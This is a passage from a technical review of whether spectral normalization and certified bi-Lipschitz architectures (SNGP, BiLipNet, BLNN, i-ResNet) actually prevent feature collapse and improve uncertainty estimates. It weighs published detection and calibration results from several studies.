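The lower bound disappears at the first correction, long before the convolution error reaches its maximum. Running power iteration on the convolution itself instead nearly eliminates the first correction, but the batch normalization factors alone raise the upper bound to 130.

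These numbers are upper limits, not measurements of any network. α would reach 1,170 only if both kernels were worst cases, the channels with a factor of 12 carried exactly the signals that the convolutions stretch most, and the ReLUs let those signals through. The factor of 12 also comes from networks trained without spectral normalization.

The upper bound can be made more precise using the weights of a trained block. It is the product of three numbers: the largest factor of the first batch normalization, read from its stored statistics; a bound on the norm of the first convolution and the second batch normalization, treated as a single linear map; and a bound on the norm of the second convolution. A product below 1 proves that the block is bi-Lipschitz.

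If the product is above 1, the largest singular value of the branch's Jacobian at any real image gives a lower bound on α. If that value is above 1, α is also above 1 and the theorem does not apply. This does not prove collapse, because the branch may reinforce the shortcut instead of canceling it. Checking for collapse requires the smallest singular value of the whole block's Jacobian, which includes the shortcut. A value near zero means that the block almost erases some small change to that input.

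The two estimates of α may be far apart. If the product is 20 and the largest singular value found at any image is 0.6, then α lies between 0.6 and 20, which is too wide a range to tell whether the block satisfies the theorem.

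## What the broken guarantee costs in uncertainty estimates

A network without a guaranteed lower bound may still give good uncertainty estimates, so only experiments can show how much losing the guarantee worsens them. Researchers usually train a network on CIFAR-10 and test it on a mixture of CIFAR-10 test photographs and images from another dataset, often the house numbers of SVHN. The detection score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 50 percent for random guessing and 100 percent for perfect separation.

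The best-known early comparisons did not isolate the effect of spectral normalization, because they did not test the same network and output layer with and without it.

### Early comparisons on images

Van Amersfoort and colleagues reported the largest improvement when they introduced DUE in 2021. They trained two existing Gaussian process methods with and without what they call a bi-Lipschitz constraint. On the house-number test, GPDNN rose from 87.6 to 95.8 percent, and SV-DKL rose from 49.8 percent, no better than guessing, to 95.9 percent. But the constrained versions also used a Wide ResNet instead of VGG-19, and their classification accuracy was about two points higher. The improvement could come from the Wide ResNet's shortcuts, from a better network in general, from the normalization, or from a combination of these.

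These two methods may also be unusually prone to feature collapse. They train the network and the Gaussian process together, with a penalty on log |K + σ²I|, where K holds the similarity of every pair of training features and σ² is the noise variance. As van Amersfoort and colleagues explain, the rest of the training objective levels off once the model fits the labels, and this penalty then shapes the features. For two training examples with similarity s and σ² = 0.01, the determinant is 1.01² − s². It is 1.02 if the features are far apart and 0.02 if they coincide, so moving them together lowers the penalty. DDU trains its network with an ordinary output layer and without this penalty, so a constraint that prevents collapse in SV-DKL might do little for DDU.

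The published evidence for DDU has a similar flaw. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-O, which contains pictures of objects outside the ImageNet classes. With a ResNet-50, DDU scored 71.3 percent, while the better of two scores from an ensemble of three such networks was 62.4 percent. With VGG-16, which had neither shortcuts nor spectral normalization, DDU scored 54.3 percent and the ensemble 60.6 percent. They take these results as support for a regularized feature space, but concede that a Wide ResNet without spectral normalization still has shortcuts, which may contribute to its good performance.

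Tests that keep the network fixed have found much smaller effects. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) proposes attaching several output layers to one network and training them to disagree. It reports little difference with and without spectral normalization, and says DDU's own ablations showed the same result. For an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, normalization with c = 3 changed each of six detection scores by at most about 0.4 points.

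Postels, Segu and colleagues varied the regularization strength in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. If distance preservation drives detection, a tighter constraint should improve it, at least up to a point. They found no evidence of such a correlation for SNGP or the other methods that constrain Lipschitz constants. The 2022 version describes the correlation for some regularizers as "only weak". They suggest this is because Euclidean distance between pixel values means little for images.

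Batch normalization could also explain these null results. For CIFAR-10, both studies used the standard ResNet-18 design, which puts batch normalization after each convolution, where it largely cancels the constraint. The experiments may therefore have changed distance preservation very little, which would make their results weak evidence about its effects.

Differences in training also affect scores more than spectral normalization does in these experiments. On the house-number test, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 83.1 percent in Postels and colleagues' study and 94.5 percent in the repulsive ensembles study. DDU scored 97.9 percent with a Wide ResNet in its own paper and 69.0 percent with a ResNet-18 in Postels and colleagues' study. Comparing scores between papers therefore can't reveal an effect of one or two points.

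Postels and colleagues also tested whether high uncertainty coincides with wrong predictions. Their networks labeled every pixel of simulated street scenes as the light changed from midday to dusk. On a score that rises when the uncertain predictions are the wrong ones, SNGP reached 66.7 and an ordinary network 25.9. Running a network several times with dropout left on at test time reached 91.2. SNGP improved on the ordinary network with a similar amount of computation, but the comparison included no version of SNGP without spectral normalization.

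### Detection when the constraint takes effect

The networks that Smith and colleagues trained are more informative, because they have no batch normalization inside the branches to cancel the constraint. Their paper sets out to explain the success of spectral normalization through low-frequency distances, and includes detection scores only to show that the training setup was reasonable. Those scores give little sign of a success to explain. For Wide ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, they were:

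| Coefficient | Against SVHN | Against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93.5 ± 2.8 | 86.9 ± 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 91.7 ± 1.1 | 86.8 ± 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 93.3 ± 2.6 | 87.3 ± 0.6 |
| 3 | 94.1 ± 0.7 | 89.7 ± 0.6 |
| 6 | 93.0 ± 2.5 | 89.2 ± 0.5 |
| 9 | 92.3 ± 2.2 | 89.7 ± 0.3 |
| No normalization | 95.6 ± 1.6 | 90.2 ± 0.6 |

The network without spectral normalization has the highest average in both columns. The SVHN scores vary so much between training runs that most of the differences there may be due to chance. The pattern is clearer on CIFAR-100, where networks with coefficients below 1, the only ones that satisfy the theorem, scored about three points lower. These networks were also slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10, and since the CIFAR-100 photographs resemble the training images, a weaker classifier may well be worse at distinguishing the two.

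Smaller networks trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits scored 98.5 to 98.8 percent with coefficients below 1 and 98.3 percent without normalization. The difference is within the margins of error.

All these networks had shortcuts. Together with the VGG comparisons, the results fit the idea that shortcuts, or better networks in general, account for much of the early improvement. But detecting inputs from another dataset tests uncertainty only indirectly, and none of these experiments tested whether networks that preserved distances better also scored better.

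### A test against known uncertainty

In August 2026, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues addressed both problems in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* by creating prediction tasks for which the correct uncertainty is known. The inputs came from 13 real tables with 4 to 21 columns, such as chemical measurements of wine. To make synthetic targets for each task, they drew a random function from a known family, computed its values at the training inputs and added noise.

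If we know the family, we can calculate which other functions are consistent with the same noisy training data and how plausible each one is. The more these functions disagree at an input, the less the data determine the answer there. The study used three families: Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees, and small neural networks with random weights.

It defines epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from limited data or a poor model, as the expected squared error of the network's prediction across the plausible functions. This equals the variance of the functions plus the squared difference between their average and the prediction. Suppose the functions have an average of 2 and a variance of 0.5 at some input, and the network predicts 3. The true epistemic uncertainty is then 0.5 + (3 − 2)² = 1.5. The main measure of quality is the rank correlation between a method's estimates and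 these true values, which is 1 if the method ranks all test inputs correctly.

On this measure, a version of SNGP scored 0.65, near the top of 17 methods, and deep kernel learning (DKL) scored 0.38. Like SNGP, DKL puts a Gaussian process on learned features, but it does not normalize the network. This comparison has the same problem as the DUE experiment, because DKL also differed from SNGP in its output layer and training objective, and it compressed its inputs to between 2 and 8 features.

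Wizgall and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on eight other methods, comparing three versions of each: the original network, one with spectral normalization, and one with strong weight decay. They included weight decay because spectral normalization also restrains the weights, which could improve the estimates without preserving distances. All versions kept their shortcuts. They repeated the search for the best settings for each kind of regularization, letting c range from 0.5 to 3. The 13 tables, three function families and five random seeds gave 195 comparisons per method.

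Spectral normalization raised distance preservation, the rank correlation of input and feature distances among the closest pairs, by 0.21 on average, and weight decay raised it by 0.01. The effect on the uncertainty estimates depended on the method:

| Method | Source of its uncertainty | Change in preservation | Change in correlation with true uncertainty | The same, with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
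| Laplace | range of plausible output weights | +0.17 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| FSP-Laplace | the same, with a Gaussian process prior | +0.16 | +0.11 | +0.05 |
| DEUP | second network that predicts errors | +0.35 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Evidential | direct output of the network | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| SWAG | networks sampled from late training | +0.24 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Dropout | randomly switched-off units | +0.24 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
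| Ensemble | disagreement among ten networks | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bagging | ten networks trained on subsamples | +0.15 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The first four methods compute uncertainty from the features of a single network, and all of them improved by about 0.10. Weight decay improved them by at most about half as much. Ensembles and dropout preserved distances better but their uncertainty estimates did not improve, which makes sense because they rely on disagreement between predictions instead of distances in feature space. SWAG became clearly worse. Bagging became slightly worse, but by about as much as it did with weight decay.

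Better predictions may account for part of the gains. Spectral normalization reduced the squared prediction error of the first four methods to 38–48 percent of its original value, while weight decay reduced it to 64–91 percent. The true uncertainty includes the squared gap between the network's prediction and the average plausible function. As this gap shrinks, the true uncertainty approaches the variance of the plausible functions, which every method in the study already tracked better than the true uncertainty, so a method's score can rise even if its estimates stay the same.

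The variance alone does not depend on the network, so it gives a cleaner test of the estimates. Their correlation with it rose by 0.08 for Laplace, 0.09 for FSP-Laplace, 0.26 for DEUP and 0.15 for the evidential network, so the estimates themselves improved.

### Whether preservation explains the gain

Spectral normalization improved both distance preservation and the estimates of these four methods, but that does not show that one caused the other. Wizgall and colleagues used a regression to separate the possible explanations. For each method, it models the change in correlation with the variance, Δρ, as

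Δρ = β₁ Δpreservation + β₂ Δlog(error) + β₃ N + β₄ Δdepth + a constant for each table + noise.

Every change is relative to the original network. N is 1 for spectral normalization and 0 for weight decay. If spectral normalization works by preserving distances, β₁ should be positive and β₃ should be close to zero, because spectral normalization should have no further effect once the model accounts for preservation. If it works by improving predictions, β₂ should account for the effect.

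Laplace and FSP-Laplace fit the first pattern. In units of standard deviations, β₁ was 0.40 for Laplace and 0.51 for FSP-Laplace, while β₃ was 0.00 and −0.08, and both intervals for β₃ included zero. Lower prediction error also contributed, with β₂ at −0.30 and −0.26. Across all eight methods, the advantage of spectral normalization over weight decay fell from 0.11 to 0.01 once the regression included preservation, error and depth.

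Only spectral normalization changed preservation much, so Δpreservation and N nearly coincide, which weakens the regression. A separate analysis therefore used only the spectrally normalized networks. For Laplace and FSP-Laplace, the networks whose preservation rose more also gained more at an equal change in error. One standard deviation more preservation went with a gain of 0.44 standard deviations for Laplace and 0.64 for FSP-Laplace, although the interval for Laplace extends down to 0.03.

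DEUP and the evidential network showed no such relationship, and their estimates of 0.09 and −0.10 could easily be due to chance. DEUP had the largest average rise in preservation and the largest average gain in correlation with the variance, so looking only at averages would have led to the opposite conclusion. DEUP trains a second network to predict the first network's errors, and spectral normalization may simply make that second network less erratic.

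Even for the two Laplace methods, the improvement need not come from a better lower bound. A rank correlation falls when a network collapses some directions, but also when it stretches some directions much more than others. The map f(u, v) = (u, 10v) never shrinks a distance, so its lower bound is 1. But two points 2 apart along u stay 2 apart, while two points 1 apart along v end up 10 apart, which reverses their order. Limiting the stretching would correct the order without changing the lower bound. Since spectral normalization directly limits only stretching, this may be how it preserves the order of distances.

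Among the original networks, deeper ones preserved distances less well, with a rank correlation of −0.57 between depth and preservation. Spectral normalization restored more distance preservation in the deeper networks, and for Laplace, FSP-Laplace and DEUP the uncertainty estimates also improved more in deeper networks. Wizgall and colleagues suggest that spectral normalization might matter even more in larger networks. That is a long extrapolation from networks with at most four residual blocks, whose depth the tuning procedure chose. Smith and colleagues' results with twelve-block Wide ResNets did not support the suggestion, although they used a different detection test.

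### From small tables to images

The guarantee fails in these small networks as well. They apply a ReLU after adding the branch to the shortcut, which removes the lower bound on distances, and many may also have used a coefficient above 1. So the experiment shows that spectral normalization can improve uncertainty estimates even when the theorem does not apply.

The results on tabular data do not settle the question for image networks, because the networks tested lack most of the parts that cause problems in image networks. They have only fully connected layers, for which power iteration works on the right matrix, and no batch normalization that could cancel the constraint. They also have no strided convolutions or pooling, and their hidden layers have at least 32 units for at most 21 inputs, so a shortage of dimensions does not force different inputs together. In an image network, the same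 coefficient may constrain the function much less, and downsampling may erase differences that the blocks have kept. Either would explain why the gains on tables do not appear in the image comparisons. The tasks also differ, since the tabular networks were tested only on regression and the image networks classify.

### Unfamiliar inputs at a familiar distance

Preserving distances helps only if unfamiliar inputs are far from the training data. Wizgall and colleagues tested this by training each method on eleven chemical measurements of white wines, again with synthetic targets, and checking whether it gave red wines a higher uncertainty than other white wines.

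Most red wines lie far from the white ones, so the Mahalanobis distance separates the two colors almost perfectly. This distance measures how far a wine is from the center of the training data, adjusting for how the measurements vary together. A second test used only red and white wines chosen so that both groups had the same spread of Mahalanobis distances, about 134 wines of each color.

| Score | All wines | Distance-matched wines |
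|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 98.2% | 53.7% |
| SNGP | 97.6% | 54.7% |
| Gaussian process on the measurements | 97.9% | 56.6% |
| Laplace | 93.3% | 42.4% |
| Laplace with spectral normalization | 98.2% | 58.0% |
| Ensemble | 96.8% | 66.6% |
| Classifier trained to tell the colors apart | 99.7% | 95.4% |

Spectral normalization raised Laplace's score on all wines to the level of the distance itself. SNGP scored close to chance on the matched wines. A certified lower bound would probably not have helped much, because the Gaussian process that works directly on the measurements loses no distances and scored only 56.6 percent.

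The true variance is a more realistic target than the classifier's 95.4 percent, because the classifier was trained on examples of both colors. When the functions came from a Gaussian process, the true variance was 1.36 times as high for the matched red wines as for the matched white ones. It separated the colors with a score of 64.3 percent, and the ensemble scored 64.5 percent on the same tasks. The red wines had an unusual combination of measurements, with less sulfur dioxide and more acidity than white wines at the same distance. The predictions of the ensemble's networks differed more for such combinations, while SNGP gave the red wines slightly lower uncertainty than the white ones.

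These results come from one small dataset, and the ranking reversed within the white wines. There, after adjustment for distance, SNGP's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true variance, compared with 0.37 for the ensemble's.

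## Networks built to keep a certified bound

Several groups have designed networks that satisfy a two-sided bound by construction. These networks must avoid all the faults of ordinary networks: underestimated convolution norms, batch normalization, ReLUs and pooling on the main path, and a feature vector smaller than the input.

### Invertible residual networks

Behrmann and colleagues introduced the invertible residual network, or i-ResNet, in 2019. Its blocks compute x + g(x), keep the number of dimensions fixed, and hold the Lipschitz constant α of g below 1, so the original theorem applies. The network reduces resolution by rearranging pixels into channels instead of discarding them.

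The lower bound makes each block invertible. To recover x from y = x + g(x), one starts with a guess for x and repeatedly replaces it with y − g(x). Each round multiplies the error by at most α, so at α = 0.9 about 44 rounds reduce it a hundredfold. Uncertainty estimation requires the lower bound but not the inverse.

Keeping every layer at the input's dimension limits the number of channels. A CIFAR-10 image goes from 3 × 32 × 32 to 12 × 16 × 16 and then 48 × 8 × 8, which leaves 48 channels where Wide ResNet-28-10 has 640. Adding channels of zeros to the input, as in i-RevNet, gives the network more channels but requires many more weights.

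The network also has to pass all 3,072 numbers to the output layer, because pooling them would void the bound. DDU stores a covariance matrix for each class, and each matrix would grow from about 410,000 entries to 9.4 million. For a 224×224 photograph, each matrix would take 91 gigabytes in single precision.

Weak branches also limit what the network can compute. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi point out that i-ResNets cannot represent the function f(x) = −x. If x is a single number, this is because with α below 1, the output of every block rises when its input rises, and so does the output of any stack of blocks.

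A strict certificate also needs norm estimates from above, such as those from Gram iteration.

### Limiting the direction of the branch

Spectral normalization keeps the whole branch small, which also rules out branches that only reinforce the shortcut, such as g(x) = 36x. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, propose BiLipNet, which limits the branch's direction instead. Its layers are strongly monotone, meaning that for some μ above zero and all inputs x and y,

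(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ μ |x − y|².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most |F(x) − F(y)| |x − y|. Dividing by |x − y| shows that the distance between any two outputs of the layer is at least μ times the distance between their inputs.

The simplest layer of this kind is F(x) = μx + Uᵀσ(Ux + b), where σ is the ReLU and the same matrix U appears on the way in and on the way out. For any two inputs, each ReLU multiplies the change it receives by a number between 0 and 1. With these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix D,

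F(x) − F(y) = (μI + UᵀDU)(x − y).

The matrix UᵀDU is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so adding it cannot reduce μ. Its norm is at most ‖U‖². The layer therefore multiplies every distance by a factor between μ and μ + ‖U‖², however large U is.

BiLipNet's actual layers contain several hidden layers, each connected directly to the input and the output, and a matrix inequality replaces the limit on ‖U‖². A formula computes the weights from unconstrained parameters, and the resulting weights satisfy the inequality whatever values those parameters take. Training therefore needs no norm estimates and cannot break the bound. BiLipNet has about 1.5 times as many weights as a spectrally normalized network of the same width and depth.

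A strongly monotone layer turns the difference between two inputs by less than 90 degrees. Between these layers, BiLipNet places orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing the distances between them. The bounds of the layers multiply, so three monotone layers, each with a lower bound of 0.8 and an upper bound of 2, give a network with a lower bound of 0.51 and an upper bound of 8.

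Studies disagree on how much of its permitted range BiLipNet uses. Wang and colleagues fitted a step function with an upper bound of 10 and found that BiLipNet came much closer to the bound than spectrally normalized networks did. In a similar test with the same bound, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi found that BiLipNet reached 59 percent of it and spectrally normalized networks 69 percent, but they tested BiLipNet without its orthogonal layers.

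### BiLipNet against SNGP

Wang and colleagues put BiLipNet under SNGP's Gaussian process and compared it with spectrally normalized blocks that had the same nominal bounds. On the two crescents, the SNGP network had three residual blocks, which gave bounds of (1 − c)³ and (1 + c)³. At c = 0.1, where the network can scale distances by factors between 0.73 and 1.33, SNGP did not fully separate the held-out cluster from the training data. BiLipNet did separate them with the same bounds, and its uncertainty map resembled the one SNGP produced at c = 0.9. The evidence consists of plots, without detection scores.

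For CIFAR images, they used three components in place of the three groups of residual blocks, each with bounds of (1 − c)⁴ and (1 + c)⁴. They removed batch normalization from SNGP's branches to make its bound valid, and also ran a version that kept it. Accuracy on the test images, in percent, was:

| Coefficient c | CIFAR-10, SNGP without batch norm | CIFAR-10, BiLipNet | CIFAR-100, SNGP without batch norm | CIFAR-100, BiLipNet | CIFAR-100, SNGP with batch norm |
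|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 76.7 | 86.2 | 36.9 | 51.0 | 72.3 |
| 0.65 | 72.5 | 86.7 | 33.0 | 55.2 | 67.8 |
| 0.35 | 62.7 | 84.5 | 26.5 | 54.4 | 61.9 |

BiLipNet was far more accurate than SNGP without batch normalization, and tightening its bounds barely reduced its accuracy, if at all. But SNGP with batch normalization, which has no valid bound, was 7 to 21 percentage points more accurate than BiLipNet on CIFAR-100. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, that lead shrank to 9 points at c = 0.95, and at c = 0.35 BiLipNet was more accurate, at 41.1 percent versus 37.0 percent.

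SNGP without batch normalization is a weak baseline. Smith and colleagues' wider network, with batch normalization between the blocks, reached 94.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at c = 0.9. SNGP and BiLipNet may also have had different bounds at the same c. Wang and colleagues appear to have applied c to each of SNGP's weight matrices, and with two convolutions per branch, α is then at most c². At c = 0.35, the ratio of upper to lower bound in each component would be 2.7 for SNGP and 18.6 for BiLipNet. SNGP's tighter bounds cannot explain the whole gap, because BiLipNet at c = 0.35 also beat SNGP at c = 0.95, where SNGP's ratio was at least 140,000.

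BiLipNet was better calibrated than SNGP on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.010 to 0.020 for BiLipNet and 0.057 to 0.069 for SNGP without batch normalization. On CIFAR-100, BiLipNet's error was nearly twice SNGP's, a difference that Wang and colleagues call slight.

None of these image experiments tested whether the network could detect unfamiliar images. They show that a moderately accurate classifier can include a certified component, but not that the component's lower bound improves uncertainty estimates.

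### Between and after the components

A BiLipNet component has as many outputs as inputs, so any change of resolution or channel count has to happen outside it. Wang and colleagues do not describe the layers that join the three components, saying only that the rest of the network is similar to SNGP.

If the components were connected directly, their lower and upper bounds at c = 0.35 would multiply to 0.0057 and 37. An SNGP-like network, however, also has a stem that expands the image, two reductions in resolution and a final global pooling. Strided convolutions between the components would invalidate these combined bounds, but would not by themselves force the network to map different images to the same output.

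Wang and colleagues made the networks narrower than the original, with about 14 million weights, so a pooled vector would have fewer than 640 numbers, far below the image's 3,072. Unless they also replaced the pooling, the certificate covers only three parts of the network, and the map from image to features has no positive lower bound.

They reduced the width because of memory. The original SNGP already filled about 95 percent of a 24-gigabyte graphics card during training, and BiLipNet needs more memory for the same number of weights because it builds its convolutions with Fourier transforms. Keeping 3,072 dimensions to the end would increase memory use further.

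### Two constants for the whole map

In BiLipNet, the designer divides the bounds among the layers. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi set them once for the entire map, by making the network the gradient of a convex function. Their design, BLNN, takes two numbers, α and β (this α is a lower bound, not a branch constant), and works in three steps:

1. A network with non-negative weights between its hidden layers computes a convex function G(y). Adding |y|²/(2β) gives F(y), which curves upward at a rate of at least 1/β in every direction.
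2. For an input x, an optimizer finds the vector y* that maximizes y · x − F(y).
3. The output is y* + αx.

The distance between two outputs is between α and α + β times the distance between their inputs. With a single number as input, the maximum is at the y* where F′(y*) = x, so y* changes with x at the rate 1/F″(y*). Since F″ is at least 1/β, this rate is between 0 and β, and the last step adds α to it. For α = 2 and β = 4, the slope is 6 where G is flat and 2 + 1/(0.25 + 1) = 2.8 where G has curvature 1.

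Each input requires its own optimization, and stopping early weakens the guarantee. A lower bound of 0.2 means that two inputs 0.1 apart have features at least 0.02 apart. If each search ends 0.01 from the true maximum, the features can be 0.02 closer than that, which cancels the guarantee. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi prove that the upper bound approaches the right value as gradient descent continues. They have no comparable proof for the lower bound, but in their experiments it also converged with gradient descent, though not with the popular optimizers Adam and RMSprop.

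Even with a shortcut for computing the training gradient, BLNN needs roughly ten times as much computation as an ordinary network. A single BLNN also cannot represent every map that preserves distances. For example, it cannot represent a 90-degree rotation of the plane, which preserves all distances but is not the gradient of any function. Stacking several BLNNs removes this limit but makes the bounds looser.

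### Uncertainty results for BLNN

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi tested the design in DUQ, which van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2020. DUQ learns a center for each class and treats distance to the nearest center as uncertainty. It normally encourages distance preservation by penalizing gradients during training, but the penalty doesn't guarantee it. Their version drops the penalty and uses a BLNN as the network.

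On the two crescents, raising α shrank the region of high confidence around the training data, as a lower bound should. Too high a value prevented learning, and at α = 5 accuracy was close to chance. For images, the detection scores in percent were:

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | DUQ | DUQ with BLNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, reduced to 14×14 | handwritten digits | 87.0 ± 4.0 | 87.6 ± 0.8 |
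| Clothing, reduced to 14×14 | letters | 85.2 ± 1.0 | 96.0 ± 0.9 |
| Clothing, 28×28 | handwritten digits | 86.2 ± 3.5 | 89.6 ± 0.8 |
| Clothing, 28×28 | letters | 90.0 ± 2.4 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 83 | 89 |

The gains on letters are large, but none of these image models has a certified lower bound from the image to the distances that DUQ uses:

- For the 14×14 images, the BLNN had α = 0.2 and expanded 196 numbers to 256, which keeps a positive bound. But max pooling had already reduced the images from 784 pixels to 196. DUQ then multiplied the features by an unconstrained matrix for each class, which left 100 numbers.
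- For the 28×28 images, the best setting was α = 0, so there was no chosen lower bound, and a projection then kept 50 of 784 numbers.
- For CIFAR-10, a convolutional BLNN processed the image before an ordinary DUQ network, which could still collapse whatever the BLNN had preserved.

Good detection at α = 0 suggests that something other than a chosen lower bound produced the improvement. Either the cap on stretching or the change of architecture could be responsible, and the comparison does not separate their effects. On house numbers, 89 percent is also below the 95.6 percent Smith and colleagues got with a Wide ResNet without spectral normalization, though they used a different output layer.

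Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also tried BiLipNet in DUQ but found no settings that made it competitive. They mention this experiment only in a footnote, and it appears to be the only time anyone has tried both designs on the same uncertainty task.

### Certified designs of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended two-sided certificates mainly to models other than image classifiers. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (Zhang, Wang and Manchester, 2026) extends BiLipNet's construction to recurrent networks, which process a signal one time step at a time. The bound applies to the distance between whole signals, and the input and output have the same number of dimensions at every step. The applications are control, trajectory optimization and trajectory generation.

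Certified image classifiers usually aim for robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, which can certify in a single pass that small changes to an image will not alter its predicted class. This certification requires only the upper bound, which does not rule out feature collapse.

*Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (2025) gives a weaker, local guarantee for networks in which an encoder compresses data into a short code and a decoder reconstructs the data. With high probability, the decoder has a two-sided bound in a small region around a random code where no ReLU switches on or off. If decoding a code and encoding the result nearly returns the original code, the decoder cannot have merged that code with its neighbors.

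The size of that lower bound depends on the encoder. A decoder that shrinks distances tenfold passes the check perfectly if the encoder stretches them tenfold. The dimension theorem is an obstacle for a classifier but not for this method, because the method maps a short code to a larger output.

### Reading uncertainty from an earlier layer

The alternative to constraining a network is to train it normally and take the features from a layer before they collapse. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, do this for classifiers that someone has already trained. They compute two numbers for each layer:

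- the variance of the features within classes, divided by their total variance. A ratio below 0.2 counts as collapsed.
- the accuracy of a classifier that assigns each validation image to the class with the nearest average feature vector.

The method uses the layer with the highest accuracy among those with a ratio above 0.2, and combines two neighboring layers if the ratio is close to the cutoff. A projection then compresses the layer's output, keeping the directions in which the training features vary most. As in DDU, Gaussian densities fitted to the compressed output measure how familiar an input is. A new linear classifier with uncertain weights makes the predictions.

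Jimenez and Katzfuss describe the aim as finding a layer that already satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition, but neither number compares distances between inputs with distances between their features. The map f(u, v) = (u, 0) from the opening example can pass both tests even though it erases v. Suppose that u is spread evenly from −2 to 0 in class A and from 0 to 2 in class B. The variance within each class is 1/3 and the total variance is 4/3, so the ratio is 0.25, and the nearest-average classifier is always right.

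The compression step shows the same thing in a real network. It raised the ratio from 0.28 to 0.50 in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, even though a projection can only discard information. The projection discards the directions in which the training images hardly vary, and an unfamiliar image may differ from them in exactly those directions.

The ratio still gives some evidence about spectral normalization when used as a diagnostic. In a ResNet-50 without spectral normalization, the ratio fell below 0.2 well before the end of the network. With spectral normalization at a coefficient of 3, it fell below 0.2 only at the final layer. Spectral normalization thus preserved variation within classes even though this coefficient doesn't guarantee a lower bound.

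Jimenez and Katzfuss then trained networks on clear and ambiguous handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 99 percent, as did the versions with spectral normalization and with features from an earlier layer, so the scores don't show which is best. The difference was clearer for VGG-16, which has no shortcuts. Its score rose from 93 to 100 percent when the features came from an earlier layer.

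On CIFAR-10, they measured accuracy and calibration for Wide ResNet-28-10:

| Version | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.0% | 0.023 |
| With spectral normalization | 96.0% | 0.022 |
| Ordinary network, earlier layer | 95.8% | 0.005 |

The better calibration may come from the new classifier rather than the earlier features, because the experiment changed both. The method is easy to try because it doesn't change the trained weights, but the size of the projection needs tuning for each network.
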